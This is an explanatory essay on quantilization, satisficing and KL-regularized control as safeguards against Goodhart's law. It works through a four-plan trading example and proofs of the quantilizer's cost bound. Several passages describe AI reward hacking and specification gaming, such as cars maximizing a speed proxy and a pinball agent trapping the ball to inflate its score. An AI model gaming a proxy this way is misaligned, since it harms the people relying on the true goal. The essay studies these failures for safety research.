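# Quantilization compared with satisficing and KL-regularized control

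## Choosing by an imperfect score from a trusted starting point

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of artificial agent that starts with a distribution of actions its designers trust, ranks those actions by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction, say the top 1%. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in 2015 as a safer alternative to an agent that takes whichever action scores highest. The index page *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the discussion, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

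The idea resembles older ones. Economists have studied satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, since the 1950s. Control theorists and the builders of language models use rules that trade off a score against distance from a starting distribution. An agent that follows any of these rules accepts a lower score than it could have had, and whether that is sensible depends on what is wrong with the score.

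### Goodhart's law

An agent can only rank actions by a score it can compute, which is rarely what its designers want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate a road full of human drivers. The designers want short commutes, but they might score the system on average vehicle speed. This is reasonable because higher speeds go with shorter commutes while everyone drives the way people usually drive. When the cars were trained to maximize the score, the correlation broke down, and commuters were worse off than under ordinary driving.

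Economists and computer scientists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The term now covers several failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four mechanisms.

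- Regressional: the score is the real aim plus noise, so whoever selects for a high score also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The players will be good, but predictably less good than their height suggests.
- Extremal: a very high score occurs only in unusual circumstances, where the relation that held in ordinary ones may no longer hold. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
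- Causal: the score and the aim share a cause, and the agent raises the score without touching that cause. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, so a learned score may reward length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this case to explain how selection can then produce longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals manipulates the score.

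The damage from selection depends heavily on how large the errors in the score can get. Suppose the score is the sum of the true value and independent noise, each following a standard bell curve. An action that scores 6 then has an expected true value of 3, and one that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1, so the higher-scoring action is still the better bet. If the noise is instead heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, an enormous score is almost always the result of an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for an agent that accepts only actions scoring above some threshold. If the noise is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, then raising the threshold without limit brings the expected true value back to what it would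 be without selection.

In that case selection is useless. It can also be harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first outcome the weak Goodhart's law and the second the strong Goodhart's law. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. The strong law is the one that worries AI safety researchers. *Embedded Agency* adds that the extremal mechanism often gives little or no warning, because the score can look fine under weak optimization until the agent searches hard enough to leave the familiar range.

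### Staying where the score works

One response to an imperfect score is to improve it, and another is to accept its errors and keep the agent near the kinds of action for which they are small on average. The second needs a distribution over actions that somebody has grounds to trust. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it. *Embedded Agency* compares the situation to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will very probably get a good apple without inspecting any, but someone who picks the one that ranks highest on a flawed test can't be as confident, because the flaw may be what puts the rotten apple on top.

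MIRI's announcement describes an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. As an example, suppose such an agent chooses among four kinds of plan, A to D. Its base distribution, γ, gives the probability that a careful human trader would choose each plan. Its proxy utility, U, is the score it can compute, which here is the profit. Each plan also has a hidden cost, c, which is the harm that U misses. The agent cannot observe c, which is never negative. The true utility of a plan is U − c.

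| Plan | Base probability γ | Proxy utility U | Hidden cost c | True utility U − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.40 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.099 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |

An agent that imitates the human trader samples from γ. Its expected proxy utility is 0.50 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.099 × 4 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.706. Its expected hidden cost is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, which leaves an expected true utility of 0.706. A maximizer picks plan D every time, which gives a proxy utility of 10 and a hidden cost of 1,000.

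The best choice is plan C, with a true utility of 4. An agent that knew c would take it, but this agent sees only the proxy utilities, where D simply looks better than C. Testing would probably not help much. Someone who drew 100 plans from γ and checked each one would have about a 90% chance of never drawing plan D, and would then find that profit and true utility agreed perfectly.

The example also shows that the quantilizer's guarantee does not require the proxy to correlate with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues define a legitimate proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations that arise under the base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy obtains. (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.)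 In the four-plan example, the correlation between U and U − c under γ is about −0.25, because plan D, though rare, outweighs the other plans in the calculation. U therefore does not qualify as a legitimate proxy, and results that assume a positive correlation do not apply. The quantilizer's guarantee requires instead that the average hidden cost under γ be tolerable, and in the example that average is 1. Neither assumption implies the other in general, and which is easier to defend will vary from case to case.

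This notation treats c as a fixed function of the plan, so it covers harm that follows from a plan by any mechanism, but only if the harm does not depend on how the agent chose the plan. That condition fails when an adversary studies the agent and adapts to its habits.

### Two measures of distance from the base distribution

"Near the base distribution" needs a definition, and the choice matters a great deal. P is the agent's policy, meaning the probability with which it chooses each plan. A plan's density ratio is P divided by γ, which is how many times as likely the plan is under the agent's policy as under the base distribution. For the maximizer, plan D has a density ratio of 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, and the other plans have ratios of 0.

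The density ratio is useful because it converts costs under γ into costs under P. The expected hidden cost of any policy is

Σ P(a) c(a) = Σ γ(a) × [P(a)/γ(a)] × c(a),

where the sum runs over all plans a. The right-hand side is the base distribution's expected cost with each plan's contribution multiplied by its density ratio. In the example only plan D contributes, and it contributes exactly 1, so a policy's expected hidden cost is equal to its density ratio on plan D. The maximizer's ratio of 1,000 gives a cost of 1,000. An agent that chose D one time in a hundred would have a ratio of 10 and an expected cost of 10.

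The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, condenses all the density ratios into one number. It is the average of their logarithms, with the average taken under the agent's policy:

KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/γ(a)].

The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, for the maximizer, and would be ln(1/0.099), or about 2.3, for an agent that always chose plan C.

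Because the KL divergence is an average, it can stay small while one density ratio grows large. If the agent that chooses D one time in a hundred divides the remaining 99% among A, B and C in their original proportions, the density ratio of each of those three plans is about 0.991. The KL divergence is then 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln 0.991, or about 0.014. This is a very small divergence from the base distribution, but the agent's expected hidden cost is ten times as high.

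### Three rules and the question between them

Quantilization samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy utility. Taylor proposed it to limit the harm a powerful agent does when its utility function leaves something out. *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* is a workshop paper in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

Satisficing accepts any option that reaches a set aspiration level. Herbert Simon proposed it in the 1950s to describe how people and organizations make decisions with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate.

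KL-regularized control maximizes expected proxy utility minus β times the KL divergence from the base distribution, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov developed it in the mid-2000s because the penalty makes some hard control problems much easier to solve.

Of the three proposals, only quantilization began as a safety measure. The KL penalty became one later, when developers began to train language models on human feedback. They fit a reward function to people's judgements of the model's answers and then train the model to score well on it. According to Kwa and colleagues, the main purpose of the penalty there is to limit the consequences of errors in the learned reward, which is very nearly Taylor's purpose for quantilization. Simon's satisficer stops early because searching takes time and effort, and its rule doesn't account for errors in the score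 or for some options deserving more trust than others.

It is fair to suspect that quantilization repackages older ideas. MIRI itself introduced it as a formalization of satisficing, and it overlaps even more closely with KL regularization. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, places both rules in a single family using the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance with an adjustable order α. At α = 1 it is the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. An agent that maximizes its score minus a multiple of this divergence is a KL-regularized agent at α = 1 and a quantilizer in the limit. For the agent that picks plan D one time in a hundred, the KL divergence is only 0.014, while the logarithm of the largest ratio is ln 10, about 2.3.

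Quantilization also comes with a simple guarantee. An agent that samples from the top tenth of the base distribution incurs at most ten times the base distribution's expected hidden cost, and an agent that samples from the top hundredth incurs at most a hundred times. These bounds follow from the identity for expected cost above.

Against this, a satisficer has no base distribution at all in Simon's version, and a KL penalty leaves individual density ratios free to grow, as the one-in-a-hundred agent shows. A bound that holds for every possible hidden cost, when all anyone knows is its average under γ, does not obviously follow from either rule. (Usefulness is a separate matter from novelty. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) grants the construction and doubts the benefit, on the grounds that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous than the model it samples from to just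 the extent that it becomes more powerful.)

A skeptic who thinks the quantilizer's guarantee restates a known result would have to find an earlier result that proves the same bound while assuming no more about c. If one exists, Taylor's contribution would be recognizing what that result is useful for.

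## Quantilization and its bound on expected cost

One way to build a q-quantilizer is to draw actions from γ until one ranks in the top fraction q by proxy utility, then take that action. For q = 0.1, this needs ten draws on average. The accepted actions keep their relative probabilities, and each becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under γ because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The cost bound follows from this factor of 1/q.

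### The exact definition

This description is complete only if the top fraction ends exactly between two actions. In the four-plan example, it does for q = 0.1, because plans C and D have a combined base probability of exactly 0.1. For q = 0.01, the cutoff falls within plan C, because plan D accounts for only 0.001 and plan C's base probability of 0.099 exceeds the remaining 0.009. Actions with equal scores cause the same problem.

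Taylor's definition handles both problems. For an action a, let G(a) be the total base probability of the actions that score strictly higher than a, and let T(a) be the total base probability of the actions that score the same as a, including a itself. (Where an action's results are uncertain, its score is its expected utility.) For any q above 0 and up to 1, the q-quantilizer chooses a with probability

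- γ(a)/q, if G(a) + T(a) ≤ q;
- 0, if G(a) ≥ q;
- [γ(a)/T(a)] × [q − G(a)]/q, in the remaining case.

The last line applies to the tied actions at the boundary. Higher-scoring actions get G(a)/q of the agent's probability, and the tied actions share the rest in proportion to γ. At q = 0.01, plan D gets 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and plan C gets the other 0.9. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, instead orders tied actions arbitrarily and gives the remainder to a single boundary action. The choice of method does not affect the results below.

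For the four plans, the definition gives these probabilities and averages:

| q | A | B | C | D | Expected U | Expected c | Expected U − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.706 | 1 | 0.706 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 2.412 | 2 | 0.412 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.06 | 10 | −5.94 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.60 | 100 | −95.4 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |

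With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution γ. As q shrinks toward 0, the agent ends up choosing the highest-scoring action to which γ gives any probability. In the example, this happens at q = 0.001, and lowering q further changes nothing. This limit differs from a maximizer only in excluding actions that have zero probability under γ. For example, a maximizer would take a fifth plan with a profit of a million that no careful trader would ever choose, but a quantilizer would not, however small its q.

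### From a cap on density ratios to a bound on cost

In an earlier post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor had already used the idea of comparing a learning system's behavior with a "natural" distribution to keep the system away from edge cases. The post that applied this idea to quantilizers and hidden costs appeared in September 2015, according to the LessWrong index.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that Q(a), the probability that the quantilizer chooses a, is never more than γ(a)/q. Q(a) equals γ(a)/q for actions entirely inside the top fraction and 0 for actions outside it. For an action at the boundary, G(a) + T(a) is greater than q, so [q − G(a)]/T(a) is less than 1, and Q(a) is less than γ(a)/q. The density ratio Q(a)/γ(a) is therefore at most 1/q.

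The second step is to multiply both sides of Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base distribution's. Multiplying by c(a) preserves the inequality only because c(a) is never negative, so the proof fails for hidden effects that can be good as well as bad.

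The second step does not use the proxy utility. Any policy whose density ratios never exceed 1/q has the same cost bound, including one that samples from the worst tenth of the base distribution. Ranking by U is meant to make the policy useful, and showing that it does requires a separate argument.

In the example, the quantilizer's expected cost equals the bound. It is 10 at q = 0.1 and 2 at q = 0.5, because all the cost comes from plan D, which the agent chooses 1/q times as often as the trader does. If instead plan A had a hidden cost of 2 and the other plans had none, the base cost would still be 1, but an agent with q = 0.5 or lower would incur no cost because it never chooses plan A.

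The same inequality also limits the probability of choosing an unwanted kind of plan, because the expected cost equals that probability when c is 1 for every such plan and 0 for the rest. MIRI gives the example of a system tasked with curing cancer, which might lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. If one in 100,000 plans drawn from γ works that way, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses such a plan with probability at most 1 in 1,000, however well those plans score.

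The proof of the guarantee does not separately assume an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* commented that the guarantee depends on such a limit, and Jermyn replied that useful limits of that kind seemed doubtful. Plan D could have a cost of a million if its base probability were low enough to keep the average cost under γ tolerable. That average must still be finite, and someone must have a reason to think it is small.

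### Why the cap has to apply to every action

Taylor proved that a designer cannot loosen the cap, even for a few excellent actions, and still guarantee the cost bound for all possible hidden costs.

Suppose a policy P chooses some action a* with probability greater than γ(a*)/q. Let the hidden cost c be 1/γ(a*) for a* and 0 for every other action. The base distribution's expected cost is then γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1. The policy's expected cost is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q by assumption, so the policy breaks the bound.

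If γ(a*) is zero, there is no bound at all, because raising the cost of a* raises the policy's expected cost without limit while the base distribution's expected cost stays at zero. Carey points out that this affects a common way to combine imitation with optimization, which is to choose the action that maximizes a weighted sum of the two objectives. When actions vary continuously, as with the force applied to a robot's joint, each single action typically has a base probability of zero. An agent that settles on one of them therefore has no cost bound, even if the action closely resembles what a human would do.

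Together with the earlier proof, this shows that a policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost for every possible c if and only if the policy's density ratio is at most 1/q on every action.

Plan C is the best choice in the example, but an agent that always took it would have a density ratio of 1/0.099, or about 10.1, at C. Its expected cost could therefore be about 10.1 times the base cost if the hidden harm were on C. The 0.1-quantilizer has a slightly lower limit, 10, and a slightly higher proxy utility, 4.06 against 4. Someone who knows only U, γ and the average cost under γ should therefore prefer the quantilizer, even though it does much worse than plan C in this example.

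### Why the best actions come first

Of the many policies that respect the cap, including imitation, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility. Intuitively, the agent does best by assigning the best action as much probability as the cap γ(a)/q allows, then doing the same for the next best action, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This procedure produces the quantilizer. At q = 0.1, the cap is 0.01 for plan D and 0.99 for plan C, so the agent assigns all its probability to these two plans.

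To prove this, let t be the proxy utility of the lowest-scoring action that the quantilizer ever chooses, and let P be any other policy that respects the cap. Since the probabilities in Q and in P both add up to 1, subtracting t from every score leaves the difference between the two policies unchanged:

Σ [Q(a) − P(a)] U(a) = Σ [Q(a) − P(a)] × [U(a) − t].

No term on the right is negative. If an action scores above t, the quantilizer gives it the maximum probability, γ(a)/q, so both brackets are at least zero. If it scores below t, the quantilizer gives it zero probability, so the first bracket is at most zero, the second is negative, and their product is at least zero. If it scores exactly t, the term is zero. The quantilizer's expected proxy utility is therefore at least as high as that of P.

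Quantilization is optimal in the sense that no policy with the same worst-case multiple of the base cost has a higher expected proxy utility. The designer still has to choose q, which sets the tradeoff between that multiple and expected proxy utility.

Alex Altair asked on LessWrong in 2023 why the agent should keep the top of the ranking, where Goodhart's law suggests that the score is least reliable. In the example, an agent that refused plan D and gave the highest-ranked remaining plans as much probability as the same cap allows would choose C with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. Its proxy utility would be 3.98 instead of 4.06, and its worst-case cost would still be 10, because C might be the harmful plan. Under Taylor's assumptions, refusing D therefore lowers proxy utility by 0.08 without improving the guarantee.

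Those assumptions don't imply that errors grow with the score, though. A designer who believes that they do, which is roughly the extremal form of Goodhart's law, knows more about c, and a rule that also excludes the highest-scoring actions can then be better. So the optimality result is strongest when the designer knows very little about c.

### An adversary who chooses the errors

In January 2016 Taylor gave a second account of the same mathematics, which starts from an imperfect estimate and arrives at the hidden cost. Let f(a) be the true value of an action. The agent doesn't know f and has only the estimate U. What it does know is that the estimate is accurate on average over the base distribution:

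Σ γ(a) |U(a) − f(a)| ≤ k.

The number k is the maximum total error allowed in the estimate, with each action's error weighted by its probability under the base distribution. An imagined adversary knows the agent's policy but not which action it will draw, and picks the f that is worst for the agent within this limit.

The adversary would never make an action better than its estimate, since that would use up part of the allowance and help the agent. So f is at most U everywhere, and the error c = U − f is a non-negative hidden cost whose average under γ is at most k. The adversary does most damage by putting the whole allowance on the action with the highest density ratio, as in the proof about a*. The true utility that a policy P can guarantee is therefore

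Σ P(a) U(a) − k × (largest density ratio of P).

A policy that maximizes this quantity must have the highest proxy utility among all policies with the same largest density ratio, so it is a quantilizer for some value of q. The problem can also be seen as a zero-sum game in which quantilization is the agent's best strategy.

The agent also randomizes because of the adversary, which could put its whole allowance on any action the agent always picked. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result for an agent that chooses a state to stay in and sees a reward signal that is false in a limited number of states. Suppose 50 states show a reward of at least 0.9, and at most 5 of them are corrupt and really worth 0. An agent that picks one of the 50 at random expects at least 0.9 × 45/50 = 0.81, while an agent that settles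 on the state with the highest displayed reward may get nothing. Randomizing improves the worst case because the agent has no fixed choice for the corruption to coincide with.

The adversary represents the designer's ignorance, so this is useful even if nature isn't hostile. If the designer can't say where the errors are, a guarantee has to hold wherever they are. But the real errors may well lie on actions that the agent rarely chooses, and then the quantilizer is too cautious, giving up proxy utility to guard against harm that wouldn't have occurred.

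Taylor's version also lets the agent do nothing, with a value of zero. It acts only if its best guarantee is above zero. In the example with k = 1, imitation guarantees 0.706, so the agent acts. With k = 2, its best guarantee would be 1.706 − 2 = −0.294, so it would do nothing.

### Carey's robust reward problem, and when to imitate

Carey restates the problem in machine learning terms. A robust reward problem consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward U, a set of possible implicit rewards I, and a distribution of human demonstrations. The agent's real performance is U + I, but it observes only U. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the average of I over them is at least −k. In the case that matches Taylor's, I is never positive. The distribution of demonstrations is then the base distribution γ, I is −c, and k-adequacy means that the average hidden cost under γ is at most k.

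One of Carey's test problems uses a video pinball game. The explicit reward is the game score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The implicit reward is a penalty proportional to the time the ball spends there. The designer never states this penalty, and the agent can learn about it only because human players seldom trap the ball this way.

This version is appealing because it gives a reason to trust k. Anything a teacher leaves out of the instructions has to show up in the demonstrations. This is plausible for mistakes that people know how to avoid, but less so for harms that the demonstrators do not notice, since these can be common in the demonstrations and make k large.

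For non-positive implicit rewards, a q-quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its expected explicit reward minus k/q. Lowering q raises both terms, so the best value depends on which rises faster. In the four-plan example, it is easiest to follow the cap on the density ratio, 1/q:

- Raising the cap from 1 to 2 lifts the expected proxy utility from 1.706 to 2.412, a gain of 0.706 per unit.
- Raising it from 2 to 10 lifts the expected proxy utility to 4.06, a gain of about 0.206 per unit.
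- Raising it from 10 to 1,000 lifts the expected proxy utility to 10, a gain of 0.006 per unit.

Each extra unit of the cap adds k to the worst-case cost, so the designer should raise the cap as long as the gain per unit exceeds k. If k is 0.5, the best choice is q = 0.5, which guarantees 2.412 − 1 = 1.412, compared with 1.206 for imitation. If k is 0.1, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 3.06. In the original example k is 1, which is more than any of the gains, so imitation beats every q below 1 and the true utilities in the table fall steadily as q falls.

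The general condition is simple. The gain per unit never increases as the cap rises, because the agent makes the most valuable replacements first, so only the start matters. Lowering q slightly below 1 takes a sliver of probability from the lowest-scoring actions and spreads it over the base distribution. Per unit, this gains the difference between the average proxy utility under γ and the lowest proxy utility of any action that γ can produce. Imitation has a better guarantee than any smaller q if

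k > (average U under γ) − (lowest U under γ).

The right side is 1.706 − 1 = 0.706 in the example. If all actions score about the same, the right side is close to zero, so even a small hidden cost makes imitation the better policy.

The answer changes if the base distribution contains a few very poor actions. Suppose that the trader followed one of the four plans 99% of the time and otherwise blundered into a plan that lost 100. The right side would then be over 100, and the designer should certainly have the agent discard the blunder. With k at about 1, the best choice would be q = 0.99, which removes only the blunder. Used this way, a quantilizer filters out bad human decisions, and its worst-case cost is barely higher than the trader's. Far more ambitious uses, with q at 0.01 or below, are worthwhile only if k is very small or the rare high-scoring actions are extremely valuable.

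### What the bound leaves open

The bound is relative to the base distribution's expected cost. If careful human traders caused an average of 500 in hidden harm, a 0.1-quantilizer could cause an average of 5,000 and still satisfy the bound. Satisfying the bound also doesn't make the agent worth using. At q = 0.1, the agent in the example satisfies it but has a true utility of −5.94, whereas imitating the trader would have given 0.706.

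It is also a statement about an average. The 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of 10, but no single decision ever costs 10. It costs nothing 99 times out of 100, and 1,000 the other time. Somebody who watched 50 independent decisions would have about a 60% chance of seeing no harm at all. The bound does limit how often large costs occur: the chance of a cost of at least x in one decision is at most k/(qx), which for x = 1,000 gives 1%. (Over a series of decisions whose effects interact, the factors of 1/q can multiply.)

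For irreversible harm, the probability matters more than the average, and using the bound to limit that probability requires the designer to know a lot about the base distribution γ. If a catastrophe has probability p under γ, its probability under the quantilizer is at most p/q, which is no limit once p reaches q. To guarantee that a 0.01-quantilizer's risk is below 1%, the designer must know that p is below one in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by sampling would take about 30,000 draws from γ without a catastrophe. With q = 0.1, it would take about 3,000.

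## Simon's satisficing, and when it amounts to quantilization

One way to build a quantilizer is to draw plans one at a time until one scores high enough. Herbert Simon described ordinary human choice in roughly this way about sixty years before Taylor's work. He was solving a different problem, though, and mostly left open where the options come from. Their source determines whether there is any bound on a satisficer's hidden harm.

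### Selling a house

Simon (1953) set out the model in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, and expanded it in a 1955 article of the same title. Economists at the time assumed that people know every option, assign a value and a probability to every outcome, and compute which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity, and wanted a rule that suits the knowledge and computing ability they actually have.

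The first simplification is a payoff with only two or three values. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The boundary is the aspiration level. This payoff gives $16,000 and $25,000 the same value even though $25,000 is better, and Simon gave two reasons why that can be reasonable. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller never chooses between the two prices. Or the seller may gain so little from additional money above some point that a two-valued payoff is a fair approximation.

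The other simplification is to examine options in sequence and take the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without asking whether another move also wins. Simon tried this kind of search on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

The aspiration level can rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so that something eventually counts as satisfactory. A more persistent searcher keeps the level and looks at a wider set of options instead. Someone with several aims, such as salary, climate and prestige in a job, can set a level for each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

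In an appendix to the 1955 article, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers. On any day, it equals the sale price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offers. But calculating it takes almost complete knowledge of the offers to come. A real seller, Simon thought, starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of the research since then, report that nearly all the dealers in a study of the online used-car market did something similar. They started high and cut the price at fixed intervals until the car sold. (The survey also dates the word "satisficing" to a 1956 article by Simon.)

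Simon proposed satisficing because people have limited knowledge and computation. The payoff may be coarse, but the seller isn't worried that a $25,000 offer is secretly harmful. Simon came closest to that worry in a footnote about a problem he had given to students and friends, in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could compute. They disliked it and tried to invent safer alternatives. Simon took this as evidence that people widen their search, but he didn't derive a rule for limiting harm.

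The philosopher Chris Tucker (2017) distinguishes satisficers from "motivated submaximizers". A satisficer in his sense already gets what she wants from a good enough option. A motivated submaximizer wants as much as she can get, but passes up a better option because taking it would sacrifice something else she cares about, such as respect for someone's rights. A quantilizer is a motivated submaximizer, since it gives up proxy utility to limit harm that the proxy doesn't measure. Simon's seller often is one too, giving up a possible higher price to save time and effort. The two rules can therefore look alike from outside even though they give up utility for quite different benefits.

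### Three rules called satisficing

People now use "satisficing" for at least three rules, and much of the argument about whether it is safe comes from confusing them.

One version of satisficing is a stopping rule for search, in which the agent examines options in some order and takes the first that reaches a set level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines a satisficer this way and discusses it alongside the quantilizer.

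Under another satisficing rule, any action is acceptable if its expected utility reaches a threshold. Simon's memorandum already lists this rule, along with a stricter one that requires every possible outcome to reach the threshold, and one that limits the probability of falling short.

The remaining rule is to maximize a capped utility, which makes the agent a maximizer with an unusual utility function. The agent computes the utility of each outcome, lowers any utility above the aspiration level to that level, and picks the action with the highest expected capped utility.

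A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives an example that distinguishes a threshold on expected utility from a cap on utility. An agent considers a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the gamble passes a threshold of nine expected paperclips. If utility is instead capped at nine paperclips, the gamble is worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the agent would much rather make nine paperclips.

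The cap stops the agent from chasing unlikely, very large payoffs, but the agent still acts on small differences between options, as a maximizer does. In Armstrong's example, an agent that has made enough paperclips keeps counting them, because counting raises the probability that it really has enough. In the trading example, suppose that profits were uncertain, and that plan C had a 99% chance of reaching a profit of 4 and plan D a 99.9% chance. An agent that maximizes the chance of reaching 4 would always choose plan D and incur the hidden cost of 1,000.

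A threshold on expected utility has a different problem. It doesn't determine which acceptable action the agent takes. With a threshold of 4, plans C and D are both acceptable, but a satisficer that always takes C has a true utility of 4, while one that always takes D has −990. An agent that maximizes proxy utility is also a satisficer if it clears the threshold, so any bound on hidden cost that covered every such satisficer would have to cover the maximizer too. One of Armstrong's commenters noticed that the rule is incomplete, and suggested that a good enough way of choosing among acceptable options might make the agent safe.

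### What random search adds

Random search is one such way. Suppose that options arrive as independent draws from the base distribution γ, and that the aspiration level t stays fixed. Let q be the total base probability of the options that score at least t. The agent accepts a particular acceptable option a on its nth draw if the first n − 1 draws all fall short and the next one is a. This has probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ γ(a). Adding up over all n gives

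γ(a) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = γ(a)/q.

Options below the level have probability zero. This is exactly the q-quantilizer's distribution, with the cutoff at t. (Sampling from a generative model conditioned on a good enough result, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes, gives the same distribution by another route.)

In the trading example, only plans C and D meet a level of 4. The satisficer takes C with probability 0.99 and D with probability 0.01, just as the 0.1-quantilizer does. With a level above 4 and up to 10, it matches the 0.001-quantilizer, and with any level above 10 its search never ends. No fixed level matches the 0.01-quantilizer, because that quantilizer's cutoff falls partway through plan C's probability mass. But an agent that sets its level at 10 with probability 1/11 and at 4 otherwise has the 0.01-quantilizer's distribution. Other ways of randomizing the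 level produce other policies, including the KL-regularized one.

The equivalence gives Simon's seller a guarantee that Simon never mentioned. Suppose one offer in ten reaches $15,000, and one in a thousand comes from a fraudster who will never pay. If the offers are independent, a seller who takes the first acceptable one has at most a 1% chance of accepting a fraudster's offer, even if fraudsters always bid high. A seller who collected several thousand offers and took the highest would then almost certainly choose a fraudster's.

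The bound also follows from the average length of the search. The accepted plan is one of the plans the agent has drawn, so its hidden cost can't exceed their combined hidden cost. The average combined cost is k, the average hidden cost under γ, times the average number of draws. This is Wald's identity, a standard result in probability, which requires independent draws and an agent that can't look ahead. With a fixed level, the average number of draws is 1/q, so the accepted plan's average hidden cost is at most k/q, which is Taylor's bound.

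This also links quantilization to the economics of search. A searcher who pays s per draw wants to maximize expected utility minus s/q, which is the designer's problem of choosing the best q with s in place of k. If each draw costs 0.1, the searcher should accept only plans C and D, and can expect to make ten draws, costing 1 in total, and earn a profit of 4.06. That leaves a net of 3.06, the same amount the best quantilizer guarantees when k is 0.1. Artinger and colleagues note that models of optimal search commonly arrive at a fixed threshold. A rational searcher would therefore quantilize if each draw cost as much as the average hidden harm under γ.

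But cheaper computing lowers the cost of a draw without lowering the average hidden harm, k. Once a draw costs less than 0.006, an ordinary searcher in the example does best by holding out for plan D, which takes about a thousand draws. So an agent that satisfices for Simon's reason moves toward maximizing as its abilities improve, while the quantilizer has no such reason to change.

### How the equivalence breaks

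Few capable agents search by drawing plans at random. A chess player's skill lies largely in not considering random moves, and a planning program that has found one promising plan usually tries variations on it. The probability that a given plan is the first acceptable one found then depends on the search method instead of γ. If the method proposes plan D as often as plan C, an agent with a level of 4 takes D half the time. Its expected hidden cost rises from 10 to 500, although its level and stopping rule have not changed.

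The order in which the agent examines plans can matter just as much. An agent that starts with the highest-scoring plans is a maximizer whenever any plan is acceptable. An agent that works upward from the lowest score will always take plan C, which seems modest and happens to be harmless here. But in a realistic problem with millions of possible plans, each very unlikely under γ, always taking the same plan would make the agent's density ratio at that plan enormous, leaving no useful bound on the harm if that plan were harmful.

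Simon acknowledged that no theory predicts the order in which a chess player examines moves. In the house sale, the environment determines the order of the options, so that example is much closer to quantilization than chess is.

An agent whose aspiration level changes during a single search still has a cost bound, but it can get less proxy utility than a quantilizer. Suppose an agent holds out for a profit of 10 during its first 20 draws and then settles for 2. It chooses plan D about 2.2% of the time, C about 19% and B about 78%. This isn't a quantilizer's distribution, since the density ratio is 21.8 for D but only about 2 for B and C. The agent's cost bound is 21.8 times k, because it makes 21.8 draws on average and the argument from Wald's identity allows any stopping rule. Its proxy utility averages 2.56, compared with 4.13 for a quantilizer with the same cap on its density ratios.

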